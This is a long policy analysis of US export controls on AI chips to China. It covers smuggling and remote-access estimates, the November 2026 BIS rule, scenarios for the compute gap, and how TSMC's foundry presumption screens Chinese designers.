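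ChinaTalk's central estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents has a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure comes from known deals. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted those held by China, American frontier labs or companies without cloud businesses. China would have to rent every remaining chip to reach 9 million, and King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000.

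Until recently, the only real limit on this route was how many chips foreign data centres had available to rent out. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. BIS could have attached conditions to exports of these chips, but had not done so when Carnegie wrote. It did not issue a rule on remote access until November 16, 2026.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Chinese customers could lawfully rent the chips that stayed in Megaspeed's data centres. Any of the other 50,000 or so that went to China without a licence would count as smuggled, though Epoch AI's model allows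 for the possibility that none did.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a licence for American goods and technology, which the department will normally refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Megaspeed says its business was lawful (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Investigations in both countries continue (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). The listing makes it hard for the company to buy more American chips, but it does not take away those it already has.

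| Route | Size in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Trend | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | 460,000 (395,000–570,000), spring 2026 | Almost stopped | Washington, by refusing licences; Beijing, by refusing the chips |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million), spring 2026, including dies made abroad | Short of HBM in 2026; could rise quickly if CXMT's yields improve | No one completely; the US, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments could slow it through tools and HBM |
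| Foreign foundries | Up to 700,000, already included in the row above | Probably falling as the stock of TSMC dies runs out | TSMC, Taiwan's government and Washington |
| Smuggling | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million), end of 2025 | Tripled in 2025; unclear since | Washington, Southeast Asian governments and server manufacturers |
| Remote access | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million), spring 2026 | Growing until the November 2026 rule | Washington, cloud companies and the governments of host countries |

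## How far export controls slow Chinese AI

The case for export controls is a causal argument with three steps:

1. Controls reduce the compute that Chinese companies can use.
2. With less compute, those companies improve their models more slowly.
3. The delay lasts longer than China needs to find substitutes.

If all three steps hold, the objection's third premise, that nothing can hold China back, is wrong. Anthropic, which would profit from weaker Chinese rivals, is confident that the steps hold. In its two scenarios for 2028, democracies have a commanding lead if governments have tightened the controls, and China is competitive near the frontier if they have failed to.

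Export controls have not clearly widened China's lag so far. Washington has restricted AI chip exports to China since October 2022, yet in mid-2026 Chinese models were only four to eight months behind US models, about the same as their average lag from 2023 to 2025. Supporters can answer that the controls have had large gaps. By ChinaTalk's estimates, just over half of the compute available to Chinese companies in spring 2026 came from smuggled or rented chips. Tighter controls might therefore slow Chinese AI more, but only if governments can close these gaps.

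### The November 2026 rule

Rented chips were the largest gap in the export controls. The Carnegie Endowment found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. The US government responded with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

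The rule applies to the chips, not to the rental. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a controlled AI chip will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), wherever the data centre is. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS introduced the unit in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. A total of 12 million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s.

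This is a low threshold for training. 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 27 would exempt any model trained with fewer operations than that. A model that needed ten times as many would take the same chips about ten years. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200 chips in Japan covers more than 40 times as much computing power as the threshold.

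The threshold is less of an obstacle to inference than to training. According to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. In principle, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of fifty unconnected sites. That would be nearly useless for a large training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange data, but it could work for inference, because each customer's request can go to a different site. BIS says it wants to prevent the training of advanced models, so it may accept such rentals for inference.

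The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. This exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can train language models. The rule is otherwise strict. It covers American chips in servers assembled abroad, however small their share of the server's value, and it applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later gives Chinese companies access to them.

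Under a separate requirement, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted. Shipments to American companies' own data centres there are exempt if the exporter reports them. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls. The rule also covers foundries that make chips for Chinese designers.

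Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with more than the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is strongest against operators that want more American chips, which is probably nearly all of them. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may challenge them.

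Suppliers have already gone further than the rule requires. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), cites press reports that Nvidia has asked the makers of its AI servers to stop supplying the Southeast Asian countries on BIS's list. Dell and Supermicro reportedly won't deliver even the servers that customers there have already ordered. Some banks have suspended lending to such projects, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If these accounts are right, the first step of the causal argument now holds for rented chips, at least for new capacity.

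The controls have other gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough power for roughly a million H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling but within its range.

SemiAnalysis's public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Some of this gap arises because China records the country of manufacture, while Taiwan records the first destination. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contain AI chips. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip market, keeps its more detailed evidence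 for subscribers.

It is unclear whether smuggling is still growing. Nanos and colleagues found that the average value of these servers rose sharply in 2026. A researcher quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) thought smuggling had peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, though smugglers may have become better at hiding it. The price of controlled chips inside China has risen, as one would expect if fewer were getting through.

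### What fewer chips do to research

Less compute means slower progress, but Parrack estimates that research speed rises only with roughly the square root of compute. A lab that lost half its chips would therefore lose only about 30% of its speed, which limits what export controls can achieve.

Rented chips make up about 36% of China's supply. If Chinese companies lost them all, replaced none and cut their research computing in proportion, their research would be about 20% slower. Over a year they would lose nearly two and a half months of progress, or about half that if half of their progress comes from following American work. The loss could be greater for Alibaba and ByteDance, which seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips. It would be smaller for companies that could move customers' work onto Chinese chips and keep their Nvidia chips for research.

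DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American models, although it had far fewer chips than its American rivals. It gave the models away and attracted users worldwide. Tim Fist of IFP told Congress that people used DeepSeek's app more than 800 million times in March 2025, compared with 5 billion uses of ChatGPT. Some people concluded that the controls had failed, or even that the chip shortage had made Chinese engineers more efficient than American ones.

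DeepSeek's V3 is weak evidence against export controls, although its engineers did find ways to use chips more efficiently. According to the company, it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. The H800 does the arithmetic used to train V3 as fast as an H100. V3 therefore showed what a good team could do with chips that the controls did not yet cover. Today, a foreign data centre that rented DeepSeek the same number of H800s would reach 2.7 times the new threshold.

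Efficient methods can soften the effects of a chip shortage but don't cancel it out, since American labs can use the same methods on more chips. Wei Sun, an analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint, expects the new restrictions to hit Z.ai and Moonshot hardest. Sun thinks DeepSeek may cope better because it has worked on efficient software and hardware and has already used Huawei chips for some training and inference.

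### Two scenarios to 2030

In December 2026 Rhodium Group, which sells research on China to businesses, estimated how the compute gap would change under two American policies. In its transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American compute, but only through large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, suppress smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales to China. Each scenario has two versions, depending on whether China succeeds in expanding its own chip production.

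| US policy | Compute gap in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. The gap peaks at 7 under the transactional policy and doubles from 6 to 12 under the strict policy. The comparison leaves out American companies' data centres in other countries, so it may understate American firms' lead.

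In 2030, under the strict policy, China would have about 6% as much compute as the United States if its own production disappointed and 20% if it succeeded. Under the transactional policy, it would have 20% or 33%. Successful domestic production would add about 13 or 14 percentage points under either policy, and so would a switch from the strict policy to the transactional one. The outcome in 2030 therefore depends as much on Chinese production as on US policy, whereas in 2027 it depends mainly on US policy.

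This matters for the self-reliance objection that controls push China to build its own chip industry. If strict controls caused China's success, the choice for 2030 would be between strict controls with strong Chinese production and a transactional policy with weak Chinese production. The gap is 5 in both cases, so the controls would have gained the United States nothing by then. They would still have helped in 2027, when the gap would be 12 instead of 7.

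If strict enforcement made the US lead in compute 12-fold instead of 7-fold, China would have about 58% as much compute as it otherwise would. If its labs shared the loss evenly, their research would be about a quarter slower by Parrack's estimate, a loss of three months of progress in a year. Under mild pacing, in which American labs work at half speed for 90 days after each six-month generation, those labs would lose about two and a half months in a year. Strict enforcement could therefore roughly offset mild pacing in 2027, but not a year-long pause. The comparison is rough, and it relies on a relation between compute and research speed that nobody has tested on a real shortage.

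Rhodium Group expects something between its two scenarios. It thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of White House technology advisers will keep Washington from committing to either policy. But it argues that both policies require the government to stop chip smuggling and unregulated renting of compute. Otherwise China can get the compute without accepting American terms.

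### The first signs of delay

Two days after BIS released the rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the next model in the company's Hunyuan series would take longer to train, but he didn't say how much longer. He complained that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. The Chinese commentator 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, counted a major release about every two months since April, most recently on November 4, and wrote that investors had expected the next one around the new year. Missing one release at that pace would set Tencent back about two months. China's lag would grow by less, or not at all, if other Chinese companies stayed on schedule.

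Alibaba reported the next day that its cloud and AI revenue had grown 53% in a year, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested that cloud revenue growth could slow to 30–45% before returning to 50% or more by 2028. He said the new rule would affect the following year's products and services. Caixin reported that Alibaba might also lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. EconoTimes, citing a Bloomberg broadcast, reported that Z.ai had postponed its next model because of the restrictions.

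These are announcements about the future, and they may have other causes besides chips. Parekh notes that Washington and the American labs moved in the same month against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Chinese companies also have less money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes their shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. It compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI in 2025 alone.

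In Tencent's case, however, chips are the most convincing explanation. The company had money to spend, since its third-quarter capital expenditure was more than six times that of a year earlier. It had paid for so much compute in advance that it went from net cash of 58 billion yuan to net debt of 14 billion in three months. It is now withdrawing from some of those contracts because of the recent changes, and expects some of the money back. That is better evidence than an executive's complaint, because Tencent is giving up capacity it had wanted enough to prepay for.

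The pattern of the damage also fits a loss of access to chips. Tencent expected delays in training, the work for which Chinese companies depended most on large clusters of Nvidia chips abroad. It expected none in its cloud business, which mainly runs finished models. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said Tencent could run these on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Losing access to distillation would not explain why Alibaba expects to sell less cloud computing.

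The case of Z.ai is less clear. The report is second-hand, and Z.ai is a much smaller company, so a lack of money or of American models to distil could also have delayed it. Executives' statements are hard to interpret too, because blaming Washington excuses a late model but may frighten a listed company's shareholders. A better test will come in 2027, when independent evaluators can see whether the capability lag has grown. The nine-month lag that Ahmed warned of would be one to five months longer than the mid-2026 estimates.

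### Can China replace the chips?

Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen model on chips from its own design subsidiary, T-Head, according to the state-run Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). T-Head plans to start mass production of two more chips in 2027, and Wu said the current ones could already support training very large models. Alibaba has a reason to praise the chips because it plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Nobody outside the company can yet judge the new model.

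Even Wu's optimistic timetable implies a delay. Wu expected T-Head's production to increase substantially in 2027 or 2028, and said Alibaba would only then have better control over how fast it improves its models. If Alibaba is typical, the controls will hold Chinese developers back for one to two years. That delay could matter because some forecasters expect AI to take over most AI research in those years.

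McGuire thinks substitution will take much longer. He argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. His figures support this. In his high case, four million chips give Huawei 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027. A hundred times Huawei's 2025 output would be 80 million chips, or about 40% of Nvidia's computing power. McGuire is arguing for keeping the controls, but he chose generous assumptions about Huawei's capacity, and Huawei would have to far exceed them by 2027 to change this conclusion.

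Critics reply that this argument covers only the next year or two. Controls remove Huawei's strongest competitor from the Chinese market, so Chinese customers have to buy Huawei's chips, write software for them and pay for its next designs. Lau predicted that the American controls would "speed up" the Chinese chip industry's development and that all Chinese companies would have to rely on it. According to Caixin, Alibaba expects most of the AI compute it adds after 2027 to come from T-Head, and will invest heavily to expand production.

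Export controls increase demand for Chinese chips, as critics say, but in 2026 a lack of high-bandwidth memory and good manufacturing tools limited Huawei's supply. Demand already exceeded that supply, so Huawei could raise prices by up to half and still find buyers. More customers can't quickly solve either shortage. Beijing has also created much of the protected market by discouraging purchases of the H20 and refusing the H200. If it would do this whatever Washington allowed, American controls are only partly responsible for Chinese self-reliance.

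Money and experience accumulate over time, though. A chip designer with guaranteed customers can afford several failed products, and its suppliers can afford to improve their tools. The objection that export controls push China toward self-reliance is therefore weak as a forecast for 2027 but much stronger for the 2030s.

### Would selling chips work better?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argues that China should keep access to Nvidia's chips because sales would keep its developers dependent on American technology and slow its progress towards self-reliance. Nvidia would earn the revenue from those sales. He also said in June that national security should guide technology policy, but that officials should be specific about the risks before they impose controls. That is a reasonable demand, even though Nvidia has a financial interest in the outcome.

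China's dependence on American chips is useful to Washington only if Washington can threaten to cut off access. It could do so with rented chips, but once Nvidia has sold chips, Washington could only withhold replacements and newer models. Rhodium Group's transactional scenario is a better version of Huang's idea than selling chips outright, because China would depend on compute that Washington could switch off. Chinese companies would know about this risk and would probably keep building their own chips.

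Selling chips to China could also reduce the US advantage substantially. IFP, which opposes such sales, estimated that with no exports or smuggling in 2026, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips designed for China, the ratio would fall below 4. If it also allowed sales of comparable chips from other American companies, China might obtain slightly more than the United States. These ratios are larger than Rhodium Group's because they count only one year's new chips, not everything already installed.

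A weaker chip would not hold Chinese developers back much either. IFP calculated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than a cluster of Nvidia's best chips with the same performance, and the Chinese state could easily pay the difference. Limiting the power of each chip therefore achieves little if China can buy as many as it likes. But Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that large sales might not happen even if Washington permitted them. In that case, Huang's policy would create little dependence, and IFP's fears would also be exaggerated.

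The remaining disagreement is about how soon AI will transform the world. Rhodium Group thinks the fundamental question is whether full recursive self-improvement would give the leading country a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. Anthropic and many supporters of controls expect a decisive advantage and think there is little time to act. Huang and others in the technology industry treat AI-assisted research as another step in normal progress.

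If superintelligence is still far off, delaying China by one or two years is worth much less. China would reach today's frontier eventually, and in the 2030s it might export AI chips from an industry that American controls had helped to build. People who doubt that superintelligence is near therefore have good reason to worry about Nvidia's lost sales. But they also have less reason to fear a US slowdown, because a Chinese lead of a few months would not be decisive either.

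## How the United States can restrict what TSMC makes for China

The United States can stop TSMC from making advanced chips for any Chinese customer it can identify, and since November 2026 it has largely done so. Customers who conceal their identity by ordering through other companies are harder to stop. Blocking these orders matters more as Washington cuts off smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, because Chinese companies that lose access to them may try to design their own chips and order them from TSMC.

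### Why a Taiwanese company obeys American law

Chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer need never enter the United States. American law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. The rule has several versions for different goods and customers. The version for AI chips dates from October 2022 and turns on three questions:

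1. Did American technology produce the chip? The answer is yes if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory or a major component of it is.
2. Is the chip powerful enough? For data-centre chips, the limit since 2023 has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, about 30% of an H100's. The limit is lower for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.
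3. Is the chip going to China or another restricted country, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there?

If all three answers are yes, TSMC needs a licence from BIS.

The answer to the first question is almost always yes, because making advanced chips "requires U.S. technology, software, and tools", according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). TSMC etches, coats and inspects its wafers with machines from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. It would have to replace all of these machines to escape the rule.

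BIS can fine a company that breaks the rule. It can also put TSMC on the Entity List, which would cut the company off from American machines and spare parts. But that would soon interrupt production of Nvidia's chips, so Washington is very unlikely to do it. Fines and orders about particular customers are more credible threats.

TSMC also depends on the United States commercially. According to BIS, designers from Taiwan and from countries friendly to the United States provide the "vast majority" of the revenue of foundries like TSMC. The company therefore loses fairly little by refusing Chinese AI orders and would risk a great deal by taking them illegally. This dependence makes TSMC likely to comply, but only the law determines which orders it must refuse.

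Washington can also try to persuade Taiwan's government to adopt and enforce its own controls. Persuasion is slower and depends on Taiwanese politics, but unlike the United States, Taiwan has police and prosecutors on the island.

### The Huawei cut-off

The first large test was Huawei, which the United States put on the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC lawfully kept supplying Huawei for another year, because the listing then affected foreign-made goods mainly if controlled American content exceeded 25% of their value, and TSMC's chips fell below that share.

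In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign foundries made with American tools. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, then its second-largest customer after Apple. Huawei could still have bought ready-made processors designed by other companies, so in August BIS extended the rule to those chips too. TSMC made its last shipments to Huawei in September.

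Commercial dependence on the United States was not enough to make TSMC give up Huawei, one of its largest customers. TSMC relied on American tools and customers just as much in 2019 as in 2020, but it dropped Huawei only when US law changed. The change ended the account within four months, without any supporting Taiwanese law.

Huawei still designed chips and needed someone to make them. It turned to SMIC, and to companies that could still order from TSMC.

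### The Sophgo case

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, thought Huawei had obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through Bitmain, Sophgo and many other established Chinese design firms. They blamed TSMC's "weak end customer checks". By comparison, SMIC had processed tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips.

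SemiAnalysis's later estimate of 2.9 million dies implies a much larger leak. Making that many would take 29,000 wafers even at 100 good dies per wafer, a generous figure for such large chips. If the later estimate is right, well-informed analysts badly underestimated the leak even after it became public.

The Commerce Department investigated TSMC's part in the affair, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. TSMC's revenue in 2024 was about $90 billion, so $1 billion is roughly four days of sales. A fine of that size would be embarrassing, but the prospect of stricter rules probably did more to make TSMC check its customers.

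In November 2024, while the investigation was still under way, the United States ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers. Such a letter can take effect within days, but it binds only the company that receives it. In January 2025 BIS stated explicitly in its regulations that it may send such letters about goods made outside the United States.

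BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the direct product approach to more chipmaking equipment in December. The following January, BIS added 16 more companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore. It also introduced the foundry presumption, which changed how TSMC must judge every advanced order.

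### One order under the foundry presumption

Before 2025, a foundry mostly relied on what customers said about their chips. BIS had given foundries one warning sign, a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But some chips with fewer transistors exceeded the performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another firm package it into a more powerful product. The foundry could not always check a customer's claims, because its contract might forbid it from analysing the design file, and performance is hard to judge even from the file.

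The foundry presumption reverses the burden of proof. TSMC must treat an advanced logic chip as a restricted AI chip unless one of a few kinds of evidence shows otherwise. BIS chose evidence that is hard to fake, above all the process node, which the foundry knows because it runs the process.

Suppose that in 2025 a Chinese start-up asks TSMC to make a 7-nanometre processor with an area of 300 square millimetres. It says the chip is for editing video.

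TSMC first checks how the chip is made. The presumption covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. The ordered chip falls well within this range, so TSMC must presume that it is for AI data centres. A 28-nanometre chip with flat transistors would not be covered.

Next, TSMC considers who designed the chip. BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. TSMC can rely on these companies' own figures, though it still needs a licence to send their restricted chips to China. An unlisted designer can count as "authorised" if it is headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries and has no Chinese parent. TSMC must vet authorised designers with a questionnaire and report their orders to BIS every quarter. The start-up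 is Chinese, so it cannot be approved or authorised.

The start-up's remaining option is to have a trusted firm package the chip. TSMC can do this itself if it does the work outside China, or the start-up can use one of the other packaging firms on BIS's approved list of 24. The packager must attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Under the rule, this count is each die's area multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, added up across all the dies in the package.

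TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the start-up's 300-square-millimetre die counts as about 27 billion transistors, which is under the limit. Two such dies in one package would count as 55 billion and exceed it. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, but only for products without HBM.

At 16 nanometres the density is about 29 million transistors per square millimetre, so a die would need more than 1,000 square millimetres to reach 30 billion transistors. Lithography machines can print at most about 860 square millimetres in one exposure. A single 16-nanometre die of normal construction could therefore always pass, and only products that combined several dies could fail.

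Below 16 nanometres, the transistor count is a less reliable guide to a chip's performance. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 with 80 billion transistors. A chip with 30 billion transistors and the same performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,900, which is above the legal limit. The counting method partly corrects for this, because it assumes that designers pack the die as densely as possible, and real designs usually have fewer transistors. A good designer could still approach or exceed the performance limit with a chip whose count came in below 30 billion. If the chip exceeded the limit, selling it to China without a licence would still be illegal, but TSMC would be less likely to notice.

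### How a disguised customer could pass

The simplest way for a Chinese company to disguise its chip orders is to place them through a foreign subsidiary, such as a design office in Singapore. The 2023 controls already covered such orders because they applied based on where the buyer's ultimate parent company was located. But the Trump administration's decision in 2025 to drop the Biden administration's worldwide limits on AI chips left doubt about whether this parent-company test still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that it did.

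BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences for such sales, but said its guidance did not require bona fide data centres to stop using chips they already had. The subsidiary loophole was therefore closed in law for more than a year while some companies may have believed it was open.

A company with no Chinese parent on paper is harder to catch. Huawei could pay an independent designer to place an order, as it seems to have done with Sophgo, or put a friendly owner in charge of a new company in Taiwan or Japan. That company could apply to TSMC as an authorised designer. BIS requires TSMC to ask in its questionnaire whether the firm is legitimate, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. A careful front company would have a real office, name a plausible customer and pay the usual price.

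The packaging test had a different weakness, because it counted a product's transistors but did not identify who would use it. Until November 2026, a customer anywhere could pass it with a small enough chip and then order as many as TSMC would sell. In principle, TSMC still had to investigate other suspicious signs, but the attestation removed the most obvious reason to investigate.

Senators warned about overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries in June 2026. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, gave the same warning in August.

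### What changed in November 2026

The November 19, 2026 rule on remote access also tightened the foundry presumption. BIS gave foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome it when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the location of the designer's ultimate parent also matters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the change by ordering through a subsidiary elsewhere.

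| Designer of a chip at 16 nm or below | How TSMC could show that it was not a restricted AI chip in 2025 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as Apple or MediaTek | By relying on the designer's own figures | The same |
| Authorised, such as a Taiwanese start-up | In the same way, with reports to BIS | The same, but the status is due to become temporary |
| Chinese, or with a Chinese parent | By the transistor count, with trusted packaging | Mostly impossible, so TSMC needs a licence or an exception |

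A separate deadline changes the rules for Taiwanese start-ups. From April 2026, they were to keep their authorised status only if they had applied for full approval, and then only for 180 days. BIS (2026) moved the start of this arrangement to December 31. From then on, a front company in Taiwan or Japan will have to undergo US government review as well as fill in TSMC's questionnaire. The government review is a better check than TSMC's own, but honest small designers will also have to go through it.

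Within a day, TSMC had halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Affected Chinese designers would generally have to use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said it would comply with the rule but declined to comment on the details.

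Most leading AI chips use 7-nanometre processes or better, so the affected customers can no longer get a competitive AI processor from TSMC without a licence. Some Chinese AI chip designers had used its 7-nanometre process until November 19, according to another of Reuters' sources. The American letter of 2024 was supposed to end such orders, but TSMC could treat a 7-nanometre chip as unrestricted if it passed the transistor-count test, as the start-up's did. Reuters could not verify how these designers had placed their orders.

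TSMC has also begun to check where customers operate, who their parent companies and main shareholders are, which companies package their chips and how the chips are shipped. These checks cover intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. If TSMC is thorough, the checks could catch more disguised customers than the rule itself, because Huawei's earlier orders passed through companies that nobody had examined closely.

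Samsung, the other foundry outside China that Chinese AI designers use, has also suspended some shipments. The affected customers include Kunlun, the chip business of the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026). Some shipments to these companies continue, and the size of the suspension is unknown. A restriction on TSMC alone would have sent Chinese customers to Samsung, but the foreign direct product rule covers both foundries because both use American tools.

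#### Phones, televisions and cars

Many chips made at 16 nanometres and below are not for AI data centres. Morales (2026) pointed out in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old and the controls now threaten Chinese companies' chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. These companies could previously show that their products were not for AI. A designer of 16-nanometre television chips now faces the same presumption as a designer of AI processors, although no single die made on that process could have exceeded the transistor limit.

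An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably grant licences for phone chips, but that the wait could seriously disrupt production, as 박 reported. Phone makers plan their chip supply around launch dates, so a licence that arrives three months late may be of little use. The rule will also burden foundries and packagers that did nothing wrong. The Korean newspaper ETNews expected it to hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms, which had used the faster route for designers from third countries.

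BIS may still correct this. The rule is in force, but companies can comment on it until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. The obvious correction would be to restore the transistor count for single-die chips at 16 nanometres, which would weaken security only slightly. Restoring it at 7 nanometres would reopen the route the rule was meant to close.

### Taiwan's own law

Taiwan's export law was much weaker than America's. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese exporters needed permission to supply them. But in June 2026, exporting AI chips to China without permission was still not a crime in Taiwan.

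This makes little difference to TSMC, which already obeys the American rule, but it matters more for small traders. The United States can blacklist a Taiwanese trader who buys processors or servers and sends them to China, but the trader can open another company the following week. Under a suitable law, a Taiwanese prosecutor could search the trader's office, seize the goods and seek a prison sentence. Several of the checks TSMC has introduced are meant to find such traders, but TSMC has no police powers.

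Proposals to make these exports a crime are awkward for Taiwan. If Taiwan copied the American control list, it would imprison its own citizens for breaking rules that Washington writes and can change at any time. For example, when Washington began to license Nvidia's H200 for China, a Taiwanese trader could have gone to prison under such a law for selling a chip that Nvidia had permission to sell. Taiwan could write its own list, but any difference from the American one would create loopholes. China, which remains an important market for Taiwanese companies, could also punish them if the law named China.

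A reasonable compromise would be for Taiwan to make it a crime to deceive a manufacturer or the authorities about the buyer of an advanced chip, whatever country the buyer is in. Such a law would address the fraud that disguised orders depend on, and it would not have to change whenever Washington revised its performance limits.

### What China could still lose

The chips that Chinese companies still obtained openly from foreign foundries in 2026 were a small part of their supply. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese-designed chips includes about 200,000 H100-equivalents from designers other than Huawei. Even if TSMC and Samsung had made all of these, which is unlikely, the chips would account for about 7% of China's compute. By Parrack's estimate of how research speed depends on compute, losing all of them would have slowed Chinese research by about 4%, or about two weeks a year.

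That calculation understates the restrictions' effect because it leaves out the orders that Chinese companies would place if they could. Huawei's disguised orders alone produced enough dies for about a million H100-equivalents, more than a third of China's current supply. If Washington allowed it, Chinese companies could design processors for TSMC's better processes and order them in large numbers, and they would have a strong reason to now that rented and smuggled chips are harder to get. The main benefit of the November rule for an American slowdown is that it keeps China from easily replacing the chips it loses from other sources.

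The shortage of HBM limits this benefit for now, since a designer that loses TSMC may find a Chinese factory to make its dies but no memory for them. Losing TSMC would reduce the quality of China's chips more than their number, since a die from a better process can do more work with the same memory. If CXMT learns to make HBM in volume, the quality and number of dies will matter more, and so will access to TSMC.

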